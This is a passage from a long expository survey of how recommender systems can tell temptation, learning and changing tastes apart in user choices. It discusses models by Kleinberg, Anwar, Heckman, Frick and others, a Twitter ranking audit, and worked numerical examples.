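- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
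- W is what she could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case she moves on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, system 2 still wants to watch. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v̄ − W from each. In the second, she would like to leave but can do so only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. She watches p/(1 − p) more items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two phases gives

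average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If this utility is negative, system 2 foresees it and she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose v̄ is 2 and W is 1, and the platform tries several changes to its feed:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A little more moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
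| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The last two feeds both raise the average session from five items to nine. One leaves the user with a fifth of her original utility and the other nearly doubles it, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, the average session reaches ten items when p is about 0.83, and at that point her utility is zero. Any further increase in moreishness makes her quit "cold turkey", and the platform loses its most engaged user without warning.

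The platform in this model wants to make its users happy but mistakes long sessions for a sign of success. It can't solve the problem by removing every moreish item, because an item that appeals strongly to system 1 may also be worth more to system 2. Suppose v̄ is 2 + 0.8p rather than a constant 2. The user's utility then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. It reaches zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions are longest, at between 13 and 14 items.

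The model shows what would happen if people had two such systems, but it doesn't test whether they do. It also assumes the user can accurately predict how much she will gain from a visit. A new user can't, so she might keep opening a feed that makes her worse off until she finds out that it does. She would then be giving in to temptation while still learning how the feed affects her.

### Temptation and the alternatives to an app

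A host who puts the chips away should also consider what the guest will eat instead. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, include this in their model. Every option has an enrichment u, which is its real value to the person, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. When she rates something afterwards, she uses the same formula with a larger λ, because Anwar and colleagues assume that people reflect more when they rate than when they choose.

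Suppose λ is 0.3 for the listener in the covers band. The app can offer her the songs she has to learn, live versions of them, or the jazz playlist. If nothing on the app appeals to her enough, she will watch television.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs to learn | 8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Live versions | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Jazz playlist | 4 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Television | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |

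An app that ranks by clicks offers the jazz playlist, and she gets an enrichment of 4. If λ is 0.8 when she rates the options, she gives 6.8 to the songs to learn and only 5 to the jazz. But an app that ranks by these ratings offers only the songs to learn, so she turns on the television and gets an enrichment of 1. The best recommendation is the live versions, which are just tempting enough to keep her from the television. The app should also leave the jazz off the screen, because she would choose it if she saw it. In the standard theory, by contrast, an extra option can't hurt, since a person can ignore it.

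The right recommendation depends on what she would do without it. If she would practise her guitar, which has an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 4.8, the live versions would draw her away from something better. The app should then offer the songs to learn instead, because she will pass them over and practise.

In practice an app doesn't know what else she could be doing. Anwar and colleagues prove that, when the alternative varies at random, the best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round, including the enrichment she gets from the alternative if she turns the item down. This strategy beat ranking by clicks, by ratings, by temptation and by enrichment in simulations with 1,000 users. It also beat ranking by clicks and by ratings in a simulation built from real film ratings. However, the film data didn't record what people had been offered,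 so the researchers generated the clicks themselves and used their own model to estimate how tempting each film was. The results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

As evidence that people behave this way, Anwar and colleagues cite a study by Milkman and others of an online DVD rental service, which found a difference between the films customers had put in their queues and the order in which they watched them. They add that one of the three of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first rental from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight with few other things to do.

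### An audit of Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for the same gap in a working recommender. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each participant's engagement-ranked timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

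Using real accounts avoids a common criticism of audits that use automated accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) explains that an algorithm may only be reflecting preferences it has learned from users, so an audit that doesn't account for users' behaviour can't show that the algorithm amplifies anything.

Across all tweets, people preferred the ones picked by engagement ranking, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets picked by the ranking were much angrier. Overall, the tweets it picked contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking.

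The result for political tweets fits the temptation view, although the difference is small. The overall result doesn't fit a strong version of that view, since people slightly preferred the engagement ranking to no ranking. The audit also can't show what caused the gap. People judged the tweets in a survey, which doesn't show which ones they would have clicked. A person may also reply to an infuriating tweet because she thinks someone should. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey.

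Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets she had most wanted to see. It was less partisan and less angry than Twitter's, but almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them, so a platform with a larger supply might do better. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they reduced hostility sharply without adding tweets from the reader's own side. That version no longer ranks purely by what users say they want, because the researchers decided that hostility should count against a tweet.

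### Ranking by surveys and quality

A platform can't ask users about every item, so it asks about a few and predicts the other answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants from industry and research. Five of the seven platforms represented already used surveys about individual items. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers. Such predictions account for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in answers.

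Other platforms score the quality of an item without asking the person who sees it. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook ran the opposite experiment by removing some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, that group was more active than other users by most metrics and viewed about 0.4% more items, but after two years it was less active.

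Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests that people eventually leave a feed that tempts them too much. But the user in the model knows immediately what a visit is worth and stays away as soon as the feed makes her worse off. If real users took months to react, they may first have had to learn how little they gained from the feed. The two experiments are therefore evidence of both temptation and learning.

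Despite both findings, platforms could lose users by giving up on engagement. Several platforms at the workshop had run long experiments in which some users got a roughly chronological feed. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, even after months or years. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of what a person wants than long sessions are. But they are still weak evidence, because the user in the table prefers either feed to staying away and would return to the one that gives her 1 as well as the one that gives her 9.

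Measuring satisfaction directly is also difficult. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

More recently, Meta has tried surveys on Facebook Reels. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), it asks randomly chosen users to answer on a five-point scale. Meta reports that a model built on the answers showed people more niche, high-quality videos and increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. If that is right, surveys and clicks don't always conflict, and the change resembled the feed in the table that stays interesting for longer. But Meta is reporting on its own product. It also hasn't replaced engagement with surveys everywhere. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a public description of the Video tab, says the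 system orders videos by how likely a person is to engage with them.

### Stated preferences can mislead too

The case for surveys assumes that people's answers are better evidence of what they want than their clicks, and there are several reasons to doubt this. Someone who asks for more documentaries may be describing the person she would like to be. The unwatched *Lawrence of Arabia* is consistent with either view, since the customer may have given in to temptation for four months or may have overestimated how much a four-hour film would appeal after work. People also can't say reliably whether they want more of a genre they have hardly tried, so a survey of new listeners has all the problems of taste learning. The experiments on anchoring and displayed ratings also suggest that an irrelevant number on the screen may change people's answers.

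Reflection doesn't necessarily remove bias either. Milli and colleagues found that ranking Twitter posts by stated preference favoured people's own political side. They contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and others, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly a deliberate preference, in which case asking people to think harder won't change it.

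Survey answers may be useful even if they are imperfect. In Anwar and colleagues' model, temptation partly contaminates ratings, but an app can still separate temptation from enrichment by comparing ratings with clicks. This depends on the model's assumption that ratings give more weight to enrichment than clicks do. If we swap the labels "enrichment" and "temptation", the model fits the same clicks and ratings just as well, but clicks become the better guide to what is good for the user. The assumption is plausible for a film, which people usually rate after seeing it, but less so for a question that interrupts a feed and takes a second to answer. To check it, researchers would need a third kind of evidence, such as whether people still stand by their ratings a month later.

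### Clicks meant to teach the app

Many people know roughly how recommenders work and, unlike the users discussed so far, consider what the app will learn when they click. A fan of a niche genre may play it more often than she feels like so that the app keeps offering it. As with an exploratory click, she gives up some enjoyment now for the sake of later recommendations, but here the app learns rather than the user.

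In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how much foresight a user needs to steer an app in this way if she is also subject to temptation. In the model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and system 1 decides for how long. In one example, a person wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The app maximises listening time. It offers the singer first because everybody listens to the singer for longer and many other users really do prefer those songs.

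Suppose the calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer 8. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses once, she gets nothing that time, but the app infers what kind of user she is and offers calm music from then on. Let γ be the weight she gives to the next recommendation compared with the present one. Refusing is then worth 10γ/(1 − γ) and accepting is worth 8/(1 − γ), so she refuses only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. She can steer the app if

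1/(1 − γ) > r_b/(r_b − r_a)

where r_b is the reward from what she really wants and r_a the reward from the temptation. Here her horizon must exceed 10/2 = 5. If the singer were worth 9 to her, it would have to exceed 10, because she would gain less each time from having steered the app. If her horizon is too short, she goes on accepting the singer and loses 2 every time. She needs no such foresight if enough other users share her interests, because the app can then offer calm music from the start.

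A button that signals disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose pressing it lowers her reward by 1, and people listen to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. She can press the button and still accept the singer just under half the time. (If she accepted half the time or more, the app would get at least as much listening from the singer and would have no reason to switch.) The first recommendation is then worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 to her instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because she can signal her preference without giving up the singer entirely. The result assumes that she knows both rewards, so it doesn't cover a listener who is still finding out what she likes. Such buttons may help few people, since Cunningham and colleagues report that users often don't use the controls.

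Users also click to change what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, asked 100 users of recommendation platforms about this, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence others' feeds. Some users coordinate, such as readers in TikTok book communities who have encouraged one another to engage with marginalised authors whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

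Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that predicts missing ratings from the strongest patterns in the ratings it has. If most users like popular books and a few like niche ones, the niche readers' pattern may be too weak for the system to detect, so it recommends popular books to everyone. A group of mainstream readers can correct this by deliberately over-rating a niche book. They have to raise its ratings enough for the system to detect the pattern, but not so much that it classifies them as niche readers and gives them worse recommendations. Under the right conditions, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform can also gain, since the extra ratings count as engagement.

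They tested the idea on reading histories from the book site Goodreads. They added niche authors to the histories of 80% of the readers who were mainly interested in the 30 most popular books. A recommender trained on the altered data served the targeted niche readers significantly better and lost very little overall accuracy. But the readers' cooperation was simulated, and few real campaigns could recruit 80% of the mainstream audience.

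Strategic clicks are a problem for revealed preference even when they improve recommendations. An analyst who read the altered histories would conclude that thousands of people had developed a taste for obscure authors. These clicks mislead because people were thinking ahead, whereas the jazz playlist misled for the opposite reason.

### Whether regret fades with experience

Temptation and learning can both lead a person to play music and later wish she hadn't, but her regret should decline with experience only if the cause is learning. If she misjudged how much she would enjoy the music, she should make that mistake less often as her beliefs improve. If she knew beforehand that she would regret playing it and did so anyway, she has nothing to learn about the music, so her regret should not decline.

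To test this, researchers would have to follow new users for months and ask them after some sessions whether they would make the same choice again. They would also need to track who leaves, because if the users with the most regrets quit, average regret among the rest will fall even if nobody has learned anything about her tastes. People may also learn to manage temptation, for instance by deleting the app during the week, which would reduce regret without changing what they believe about the content. And if the app gets better at tempting them, regret could rise even while they are learning. It would therefore help to ask people before a session how satisfied they expect to be. Someone who is learning predicts badly at first and then improves, whereas someone giving in to temptation may correctly predict her dissatisfaction and press play anyway.

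Kleinberg and colleagues, Anwar and colleagues, and Milli and colleagues don't report such a test. The first two present theoretical models, and the third audited people's Twitter timelines at one point in time. Anwar and colleagues cite qualitative studies in which people regretted their time on content platforms and YouTube users described being "sucked down a rabbit hole" of videos they considered mediocre, but they don't report whether the regret faded. The Paris music experiment comes closer. The gap between predicted and actual enjoyment shrank over 50 rounds, as expected if people were learning. But its participants had to listen to one-minute samples in a laboratory, with no playlist that continued automatically and nothing else they had meant to be doing.

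## Whether choices can tell learning from changing tastes

Most analysts have a record of people's choices but no surveys of their satisfaction or regret. People tend to repeat their choices, so a listener who played jazz last month is more likely than others to play it this month. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, separates two explanations. Playing jazz may have changed something that affects her later choices, which he calls true state dependence. Or she may have liked jazz more than other people all along, so that last month's play predicts this month's without affecting it, which he calls spurious state dependence.

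The difference matters to anyone who wants to influence later choices. In Heckman's example, a temporary job scheme has lasting benefits if being out of work makes a person more likely to be out of work again, but the benefits end with the scheme if some people are simply more prone to unemployment. A free month of jazz will create jazz listeners only if the state dependence is true, meaning that listening to jazz itself makes people more likely to listen to it later.

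True state dependence can come from learning or from taste change. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) discusses both, calling learning "experimentation" and taste change "habit formation". So an analyst who has ruled out a lasting taste as the reason for a repeated choice still has to decide whether the person's tastes or beliefs changed.

### Urns that differ and urns that change

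Heckman illustrates the problem with urns. Suppose each listener draws a ball from her own urn every month and puts it back. She plays jazz if the ball is red and pop if it is black. In half the urns, 80% of the balls are red, and in the other half, 20% are. Of the people who drew red last month, four in five own a mostly red urn, so the share who draw red again is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Among people who drew black last month, only 32% draw red. In the combined log, playing jazz once would appear to make a person more than twice as likely to play it again, although no draw has changed any urn.

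Now suppose everybody starts with the same urn, and whoever draws a red ball adds more red ones. Here past draws do affect later ones. Heckman also describes urns in which someone replaces a random selection of balls each month, whatever the owner drew. This resembles a taste that drifts for reasons unrelated to what the listener plays.

Heckman argues that an analyst needs to follow the same people over time to tell such cases apart. If a listener's urn never changes, her chance of drawing red is the same early and late in her history. The analyst can also estimate the effect of past draws while giving each person a separate baseline. Without separate baselines, the estimate is too high, because people with redder urns have drawn more red balls in the past and will draw more in the future.

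Heckman applied a more general model to the employment of married women. Among women past their childbearing years, having worked before made later work more likely, even after he allowed for lasting differences between them. The effect was weak for younger women. Methods that controlled poorly for differences between women greatly overstated the effect of past work.

Even a long record of the same people's choices sometimes can't show whether those choices affect later ones. Suppose each play is a draw from the listener's own urn, which starts with one red and one black ball, and after each draw she puts the ball back with another of the same colour. The chance that she draws red twice in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Now suppose instead that the urns never change, but the proportion p of red balls is spread evenly across listeners from 0 to 1. The chance of two reds in a row is then the average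 of p² over that range, which is also 1/3. The two cases give the same probability for every sequence of draws, however long, even though plays affect later choices only in the first case.

Heckman's own version avoids this problem because a black draw adds nothing to the urn, so drawing red then black has a different probability from drawing black then red. Whether an analyst can use the log to tell learning from changing tastes therefore depends on exactly how experience changes people, which the analyst usually has to assume.

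### Dynamic random utility

Frick and colleagues ask what choices can reveal when the analyst assumes very little about how tastes evolve. Their general model extends random utility to a series of choices and allows any relationship between a person's utility today and their utility yesterday. The analyst sees only what share of a large population chooses each option, and how those shares depend on earlier choices. In the basic version, consuming something doesn't affect later utility.

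Even this permissive model rules out some patterns of choice. In one of their examples, 80% of customers buy brand x and 20% buy brand y. On the next occasion, 90% of x's customers buy x, compared with 60% of y's. Suppose that a third brand, z, had also been available on the first occasion, and had taken 5 points of market share from y and none from x. The same people would have bought x, so 90% of them should still buy x next time. If seeing z changed what they did later, the model would be wrong. The percentages for y's and z's customers may differ, as long as 60% of the two groups combined buy x next time. For example, 65% of y's remaining customers and 45% of z's could buy it.

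#### Why one period is not enough

Two special cases of the model describe changing tastes and learned tastes. In evolving utility, the person's taste changes over time. In gradual learning, her taste is fixed but unknown to her, and her utility for each option is what she expects it to be worth, given what she has learned so far.

Learning and changing tastes look identical in a single period. Suppose 60% of listeners play pop and 40% play jazz. Perhaps 60% currently like pop better. Or perhaps none of the listeners is sure, and their experiences so far have led 60% to expect to like pop better. Either way, each listener picks the genre she rates higher, and her choices that day can't show whether that rating is a taste or an expectation.

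A person who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule can't predict which way her expectations will move, though she may be able to predict how her tastes will change. If a listener thought she would be more optimistic about jazz next month, she would have reason to be more optimistic now. Her expectations over time form what mathematicians call a martingale.

One test of the rule uses plans that a person can't revise later. Suppose a listener must choose one of three plans for the next two months: pop in both, jazz in both, or pop followed by jazz. If her taste is fixed, she should choose two months of whichever genre she expects to enjoy more, and she should never strictly prefer the mixed plan. She might prefer it if she expects her taste to shift towards jazz, or expects to be tired of pop by the second month. Frick and colleagues prove that, under their other assumptions, gradual learning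 can explain the choices exactly when nobody picks the mixed plan over both of the others.

They also give a test, which they call consumption inertia, that uses only ordinary choices. If some listeners choose pop when jazz is also available, and next month choose between just those two, at least some of them must choose pop again. The reasoning is that if every possible experience in between would have turned a listener towards jazz, she should have preferred jazz to begin with.

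The test needs a choice between two options, because with three it can fail even for a learner. Suppose pop is worth 6 to a listener. She knows that she loves either rap or classical and hates the other, but not which one she loves. The one she loves is worth 10 and the other 0, so she expects 5 from each and starts with pop. Once she finds out which one she loves, she will never again choose pop from the three, but if she is offered only pop and rap, she has an even chance of choosing pop.

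Inertia is a weak requirement. If 99% of pop listeners switched to jazz the next month, gradual learning could still explain it. Passing the test also does not rule out taste change. In the brand example, 40% of y's customers buy y again, so learning could be the cause, but changing tastes could produce similar figures without any learning. Suppose each customer keeps her taste with probability one quarter and otherwise draws a new one, which favours x 80% of the time. Then 85% of x's customers and 60% of y's would buy x on the next occasion, close to the original 90% and 60%.

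#### Duraj's conditions for learning

*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) extends the model to choices whose results also depend on events outside the person's control. In one example, a student picks courses and internships while still finding out which careers she would like and which she could get. Like Frick and colleagues, Duraj finds that evolving utility and gradual learning coincide when there is only one period.

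He then gives three conditions under which an evolving utility can be read as gradual learning. The student must rank two options the same way whether she would receive them now or next period, with everything else unchanged. She must trade off the present against the future at the same rate after every history. And she must prefer to get the better of two options first. The last two conditions concern her patience. It is mainly the first that separates learning from taste change, because it fails if she foresees her taste changing enough to reverse the ranking.

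Duraj also assumes that the analyst sees the outcomes of people's choices and so can test whether their beliefs are correct. He describes an employer who hires fewer people from one group. The employer may care about a worker's group, or may wrongly expect workers from that group to fail. With records of how the hired workers performed, the analyst can compare their actual success rate with the beliefs implied by the employer's decisions. For a music listener, the closest equivalent to a worker's performance is how much she enjoyed a track, which a log of plays doesn't record.

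#### Feedback from choices to preferences

Frick and colleagues say that their main results extend to habits and experimentation, but their basic model leaves out any effect of choices on later preferences. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, preprint, August 2026) allows one such effect. In its model, people estimate from others' behaviour how preferences are distributed in the population, and that estimate influences their own preferences. For example, investors infer the mood of the market from others' trades and become more or less willing to hold risky assets.

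Pramanik's main claim is that when this kind of feedback shows up in behaviour, no dynamic random utility model with independently evolving preferences can produce the same choices. If the proof is right, enough data could in principle reveal that choices feed back into preferences. But the feedback works through what a population appears to like, so in music it is more like the influence of a chart than a habit one listener forms alone. The result also doesn't separate beliefs from tastes. For example, an investor who sees others buying a share may feel bolder, or may conclude that the buyers know something about the company.

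### The average-belief test

Choices reveal so little about beliefs that it would help to ask people about their beliefs directly. If people are learning, and their starting beliefs are right on average, their average expectation should not change.

Suppose many listeners are like the one who expected to enjoy an unfamiliar genre at 5. Their true averages for the genre vary around 5 with variance k = 4, and each listener's scores for individual tracks vary around her own average with variance h = 4. Each listener hears one randomly chosen track and then says how much she expects to enjoy the next. Across listeners, scores for the first track have variance k + h = 8, or a standard deviation of about 2.8. As in the earlier example, each listener's expectation moves halfway from 5 to her score, so the changes in expectation have a standard deviation of about 1.4 and the average expectation stays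 at 5.

Suppose instead that the listeners already know their tastes, which average 5, and that the genre is habit-forming, so each track adds 0.5 to each listener's enjoyment of later ones. After one track, everyone's expectation is 0.5 higher, and the average expectation rises to 5.5.

With 100 listeners, the average change among learners would typically be within about 1.4/√100 = 0.14 of zero, so a shift of 0.5 would be easy to detect. Another sign of learning is that the individual changes shrink, from 1.4 after the first track to 0.8 after the second and 0.6 after the third, because learners learn less from each track than from the one before.

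Researchers would have to survey everyone who heard the track, including those who lost interest. Suppose the alternative is a familiar genre worth 4, and listeners drop the new genre when they expect it to be worth less. After one track, 24% drop it. The rest expect 5.6 on average, so a survey of current listeners would show a rise of 0.6 even though nobody's taste had changed.

The same calculation shows why the test doesn't work on choice shares. Everyone plays the new genre at first, because they expect 5 from it and 4 from the alternative. After one track, its share falls from 100% to 76%. If the alternative were worth 6, nobody would choose the new genre at first, but hearing one track in a café would raise its share from 0% to 24%. In both cases the average expectation is still 5 after the track. An analyst who saw only the shares might conclude that tastes had moved against the genre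 in the first case and towards it in the second.

#### When average expectations mislead

The test can also fail even when the researcher asks about beliefs, because people's starting beliefs may be biased, as they seem to have been for classical music and jazz in the Paris experiment. Suppose the listeners expect 5 but their true average is 6. After one track, their average expectation rises to 5.5, exactly as it would if they were forming the habit.

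Asking people to rate each track as well would separate these cases. The table shows the average ratings for three tracks in a row. It assumes that satiation lowers the rating of each further track by 0.5, and that people can tell how habit and satiation affect them.

| Explanation | Average expectation before tracks 1, 2 and 3 | Average rating of tracks 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, with accurate starting beliefs | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
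| Learning, with starting beliefs 1 point too low | 5, 5.5, 5.7 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Habit | 5, 5.5, 6 | 5, 5.5, 6 |
| Satiation | 5, 4.5, 4 | 5, 4.5, 4 |

When people learn, their expectations approach ratings that stay level. When their tastes change, the ratings themselves move.

In a log of plays, a pause after five jazz tracks can mean satiation or dislike, and only a later return to jazz would distinguish the two. If the app reads the pause as dislike and stops offering jazz, the log won't show whether the listener would have come back. Satiation can also offset a habit. If satiation subtracts 0.5 per track and habit adds 0.5, average expectations and ratings both stay at 5, as they do for learners with accurate beliefs.

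Taste change can also leave the average unchanged by pushing people in opposite directions, as recommendations do in Dean and Morgenstern's model. The average expectation could stay at 5 while individual expectations spread out, as they also do when people learn. Ratings would again help distinguish the two, because the spread of ratings is the same for every track among learners, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, but grows if tastes are polarising.

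### Structural models of learning and habit

Economists who study shopping records rarely have surveys of beliefs, so they often fit a structural model to the purchases, which specifies how people form beliefs and make decisions. In *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Erdem and Keane (1996) assume that shoppers are unsure about the attributes of brands. Shoppers get noisy signals about a brand from using it and from seeing advertisements for it, and they combine these signals by Bayes' rule. In one version of the model, shoppers buy whatever looks best now, while in the other they plan ahead and may try a brand to learn about it. Because the purchase records don't include these signals, Erdem and Keane simulate many possible ones and look for the parameters that make the actual purchases most probable.

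Such a model can separate learning from habit because past purchases affect choices differently in each case. *Learning Models*, a survey of this research, says that assuming Bayesian shoppers "imposes a very special structure" on the effect of past choices. If each use of a brand gives an equally informative signal, a shopper's belief depends on the number and average of the signals but not their order, and each new signal matters less than the last. A simple habit gives the most weight to recent purchases, and its effect needn't weaken with experience.

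However, a taste that grows quickly at first and then levels off would also make early purchases matter most, and a shopper who forgets what she learned would rely mainly on recent ones. If the assumed process is wrong, the model may attribute habit to learning or the reverse. In Erdem and Keane's model, past purchases affect later ones only through beliefs, so it could not have found a habit. *Learning Models* reports that the model produced both a value of information and brand loyalty. Loyalty in purchases therefore doesn't prove that tastes have changed, since a cautious shopper may stick to a familiar brand simply because she knows what she will get.

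Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that people tended to buy the brands of packaged consumer goods they had bought before. This remained true after flexible controls for lasting differences in taste, and unobserved taste shocks that carry over from one purchase to the next did not explain it. They then considered three causes: loyalty, in which buying or using a brand changes preferences; the effort of searching for alternatives; and learning. They report that their data fit loyalty but not search or learning.

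This is some of the best evidence from purchases that consumption changes tastes. But we would expect learning to matter little for packaged goods, since many shoppers have bought the same few brands for years. Learning could easily be the main cause of repeated choices among people who are new to a music genre.

The estimates also depend on what happened before the records began. A household's first recorded purchase already reflects earlier ones, and households first recorded buying a brand tend to be those that like it. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, by Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, finds that common shortcuts for handling this can bias the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5. The bias is likely even in fairly long records. A music app has the same problem with a new subscriber, whose first plays reflect years of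 listening elsewhere.

Models in which people plan ahead also need an assumption about the random part of utility. Many add an independent random term to every action, including waiting, because this makes estimation easier. Frick and colleagues show that this distorts the value of information. They describe a student with offers from two PhD programmes, who will visit both and can decide before or after the visits. She loses nothing by waiting and may learn something, so she should wait. In the model, though, each option comes with a random bonus that she receives when she decides. The larger of the two bonuses is positive on average, and an impatient student wants it sooner. The model therefore predicts that she will decide before the visits more than half the time, which is a serious flaw if it is meant to measure how much people explore.

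Economists can assume less, but their answers are then less precise. In *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) estimate a range for the strength of habitual brand loyalty without assuming a particular formula for demand. They report that extra instruments and restrictions from economic theory can narrow the range. An instrument is something that changed what people bought for reasons unrelated to their tastes. A discount last month might be one, since it would have led some shoppers to buy a brand they don't usually choose.

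### What a click log would need

An ordinary click log may lack four things that would help separate learning from taste change: the options the listener saw, some randomness in what she heard, her expectations before listening and her satisfaction afterwards.

A record of the options, including their positions on the screen, would show whether jazz plays rose because the listener changed or because the app offered more jazz. But in a personalised feed, the options depend on what the listener played before, which complicates comparisons between listeners. In a similar example from Frick and colleagues, 30% of parents choose private care at a school with three after-school options, while 20% do at a school with only two of those options. Adding an option shouldn't make another one more popular, so the parents seem inconsistent. But they chose the schools themselves, and those who chose the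 first school may have needed private care more. Likewise, two listeners may have different feeds because their tastes already differed.

Random exposure would settle whether the state dependence is true or spurious. In slides about their model, Frick and colleagues use lotteries to separate what a choice reveals from the effect of consumption. Suppose a music app has a "surprise me" button that plays jazz or pop at random. Everyone who presses it has made the same choice, so on average the people who hear jazz have the same tastes beforehand as those who hear pop. If 40% of the jazz group and 30% of the pop group choose jazz the following week, the track they heard caused the difference. The comparison would not show whether the track changed people's beliefs or their tastes.

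To tell learning from habit, the app could ask listeners how much they expect to enjoy the track before they hear it, then ask them to rate it afterwards. Researchers have already surveyed users of the film site MovieLens about their beliefs. If the effect comes from learning, people who enjoyed the jazz track more than they expected should play more jazz than listeners in the pop group, and people who were disappointed should play less. If it comes from a habit that affects everyone, even the disappointed listeners should play more.

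A polarising taste change could still look like learning, because it too would draw in people who enjoyed the track and put off those who didn't. To tell them apart, the app would need ratings of several more randomly chosen jazz tracks. A listener's average rating should stay the same while her expectations improve if she is only learning, but should rise or fall if her taste is changing. Repeating the ratings after a month without jazz would also help distinguish a lasting change from satiation.

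The Paris experiment recorded the options and people's satisfaction, but it had neither random exposure nor a direct measure of what people expected beforehand.

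## What a system can infer from a user who is still learning

Most recommenders have to rely on what a listener accepts and refuses. This record is easy to misread, even if her tastes are fixed and only her knowledge of them changes. Several groups of computer scientists have worked out what a system can still infer from it, and how much longer that takes than it would if she reported her enjoyment.

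### Nine refusals that count as one

Suppose an app offers a listener ten tracks from a genre that is new to her. She accepts the first and refuses the other nine. If the app is designed on the assumption that she already knows her tastes, it might compare the possibility that she likes the genre and accepts 80% of offers with the possibility that she dislikes it and accepts 20%. Each refusal multiplies the odds that she dislikes the genre by four, and the one acceptance divides them by four. If the odds start even, they end at 4⁸ to 1, or about 65,000 to 1.

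Now suppose she is learning, like the listener who drops a new genre if its first track scores below 3. She drops it 6.7% of the time if her true average for the genre is 6, and 69% of the time if it is 2. The odds of dislike are therefore only about 10 to 1, and roughly one in eleven listeners who drop the genre would have enjoyed it. All of this evidence comes from the first refusal, and the other eight add nothing because she heard no more of the genre in between.

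Ordinary noise in clicks averages out as the log gets longer, but this error grows. Each time the app offers the genre and she refuses, it computes a lower probability that she likes it, even though the refusal adds no new information about her taste.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the error in simulations in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). Each simulated person made five choices among four options with unknown success rates, and learned about them by one of five rules. The researchers then inferred the success rates from the choices alone, once using the person's actual learning rule and once assuming that the person knew the rates all along and occasionally made mistakes. Assuming known rates made the inference worse for all five rules. For three of them, the true rates looked less likely than before the researchers saw any choices, so a system would have done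 better to ignore the choices.

### A user who accepts anything not clearly worse

To do better, a system needs a model of how the user learns. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, suppose that she keeps a confidence interval for each kind of item, meaning a range that probably contains her true average enjoyment. In the simplest version of their model, the interval for kind i is

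her average enjoyment so far ± √(2α ln n / nᵢ)

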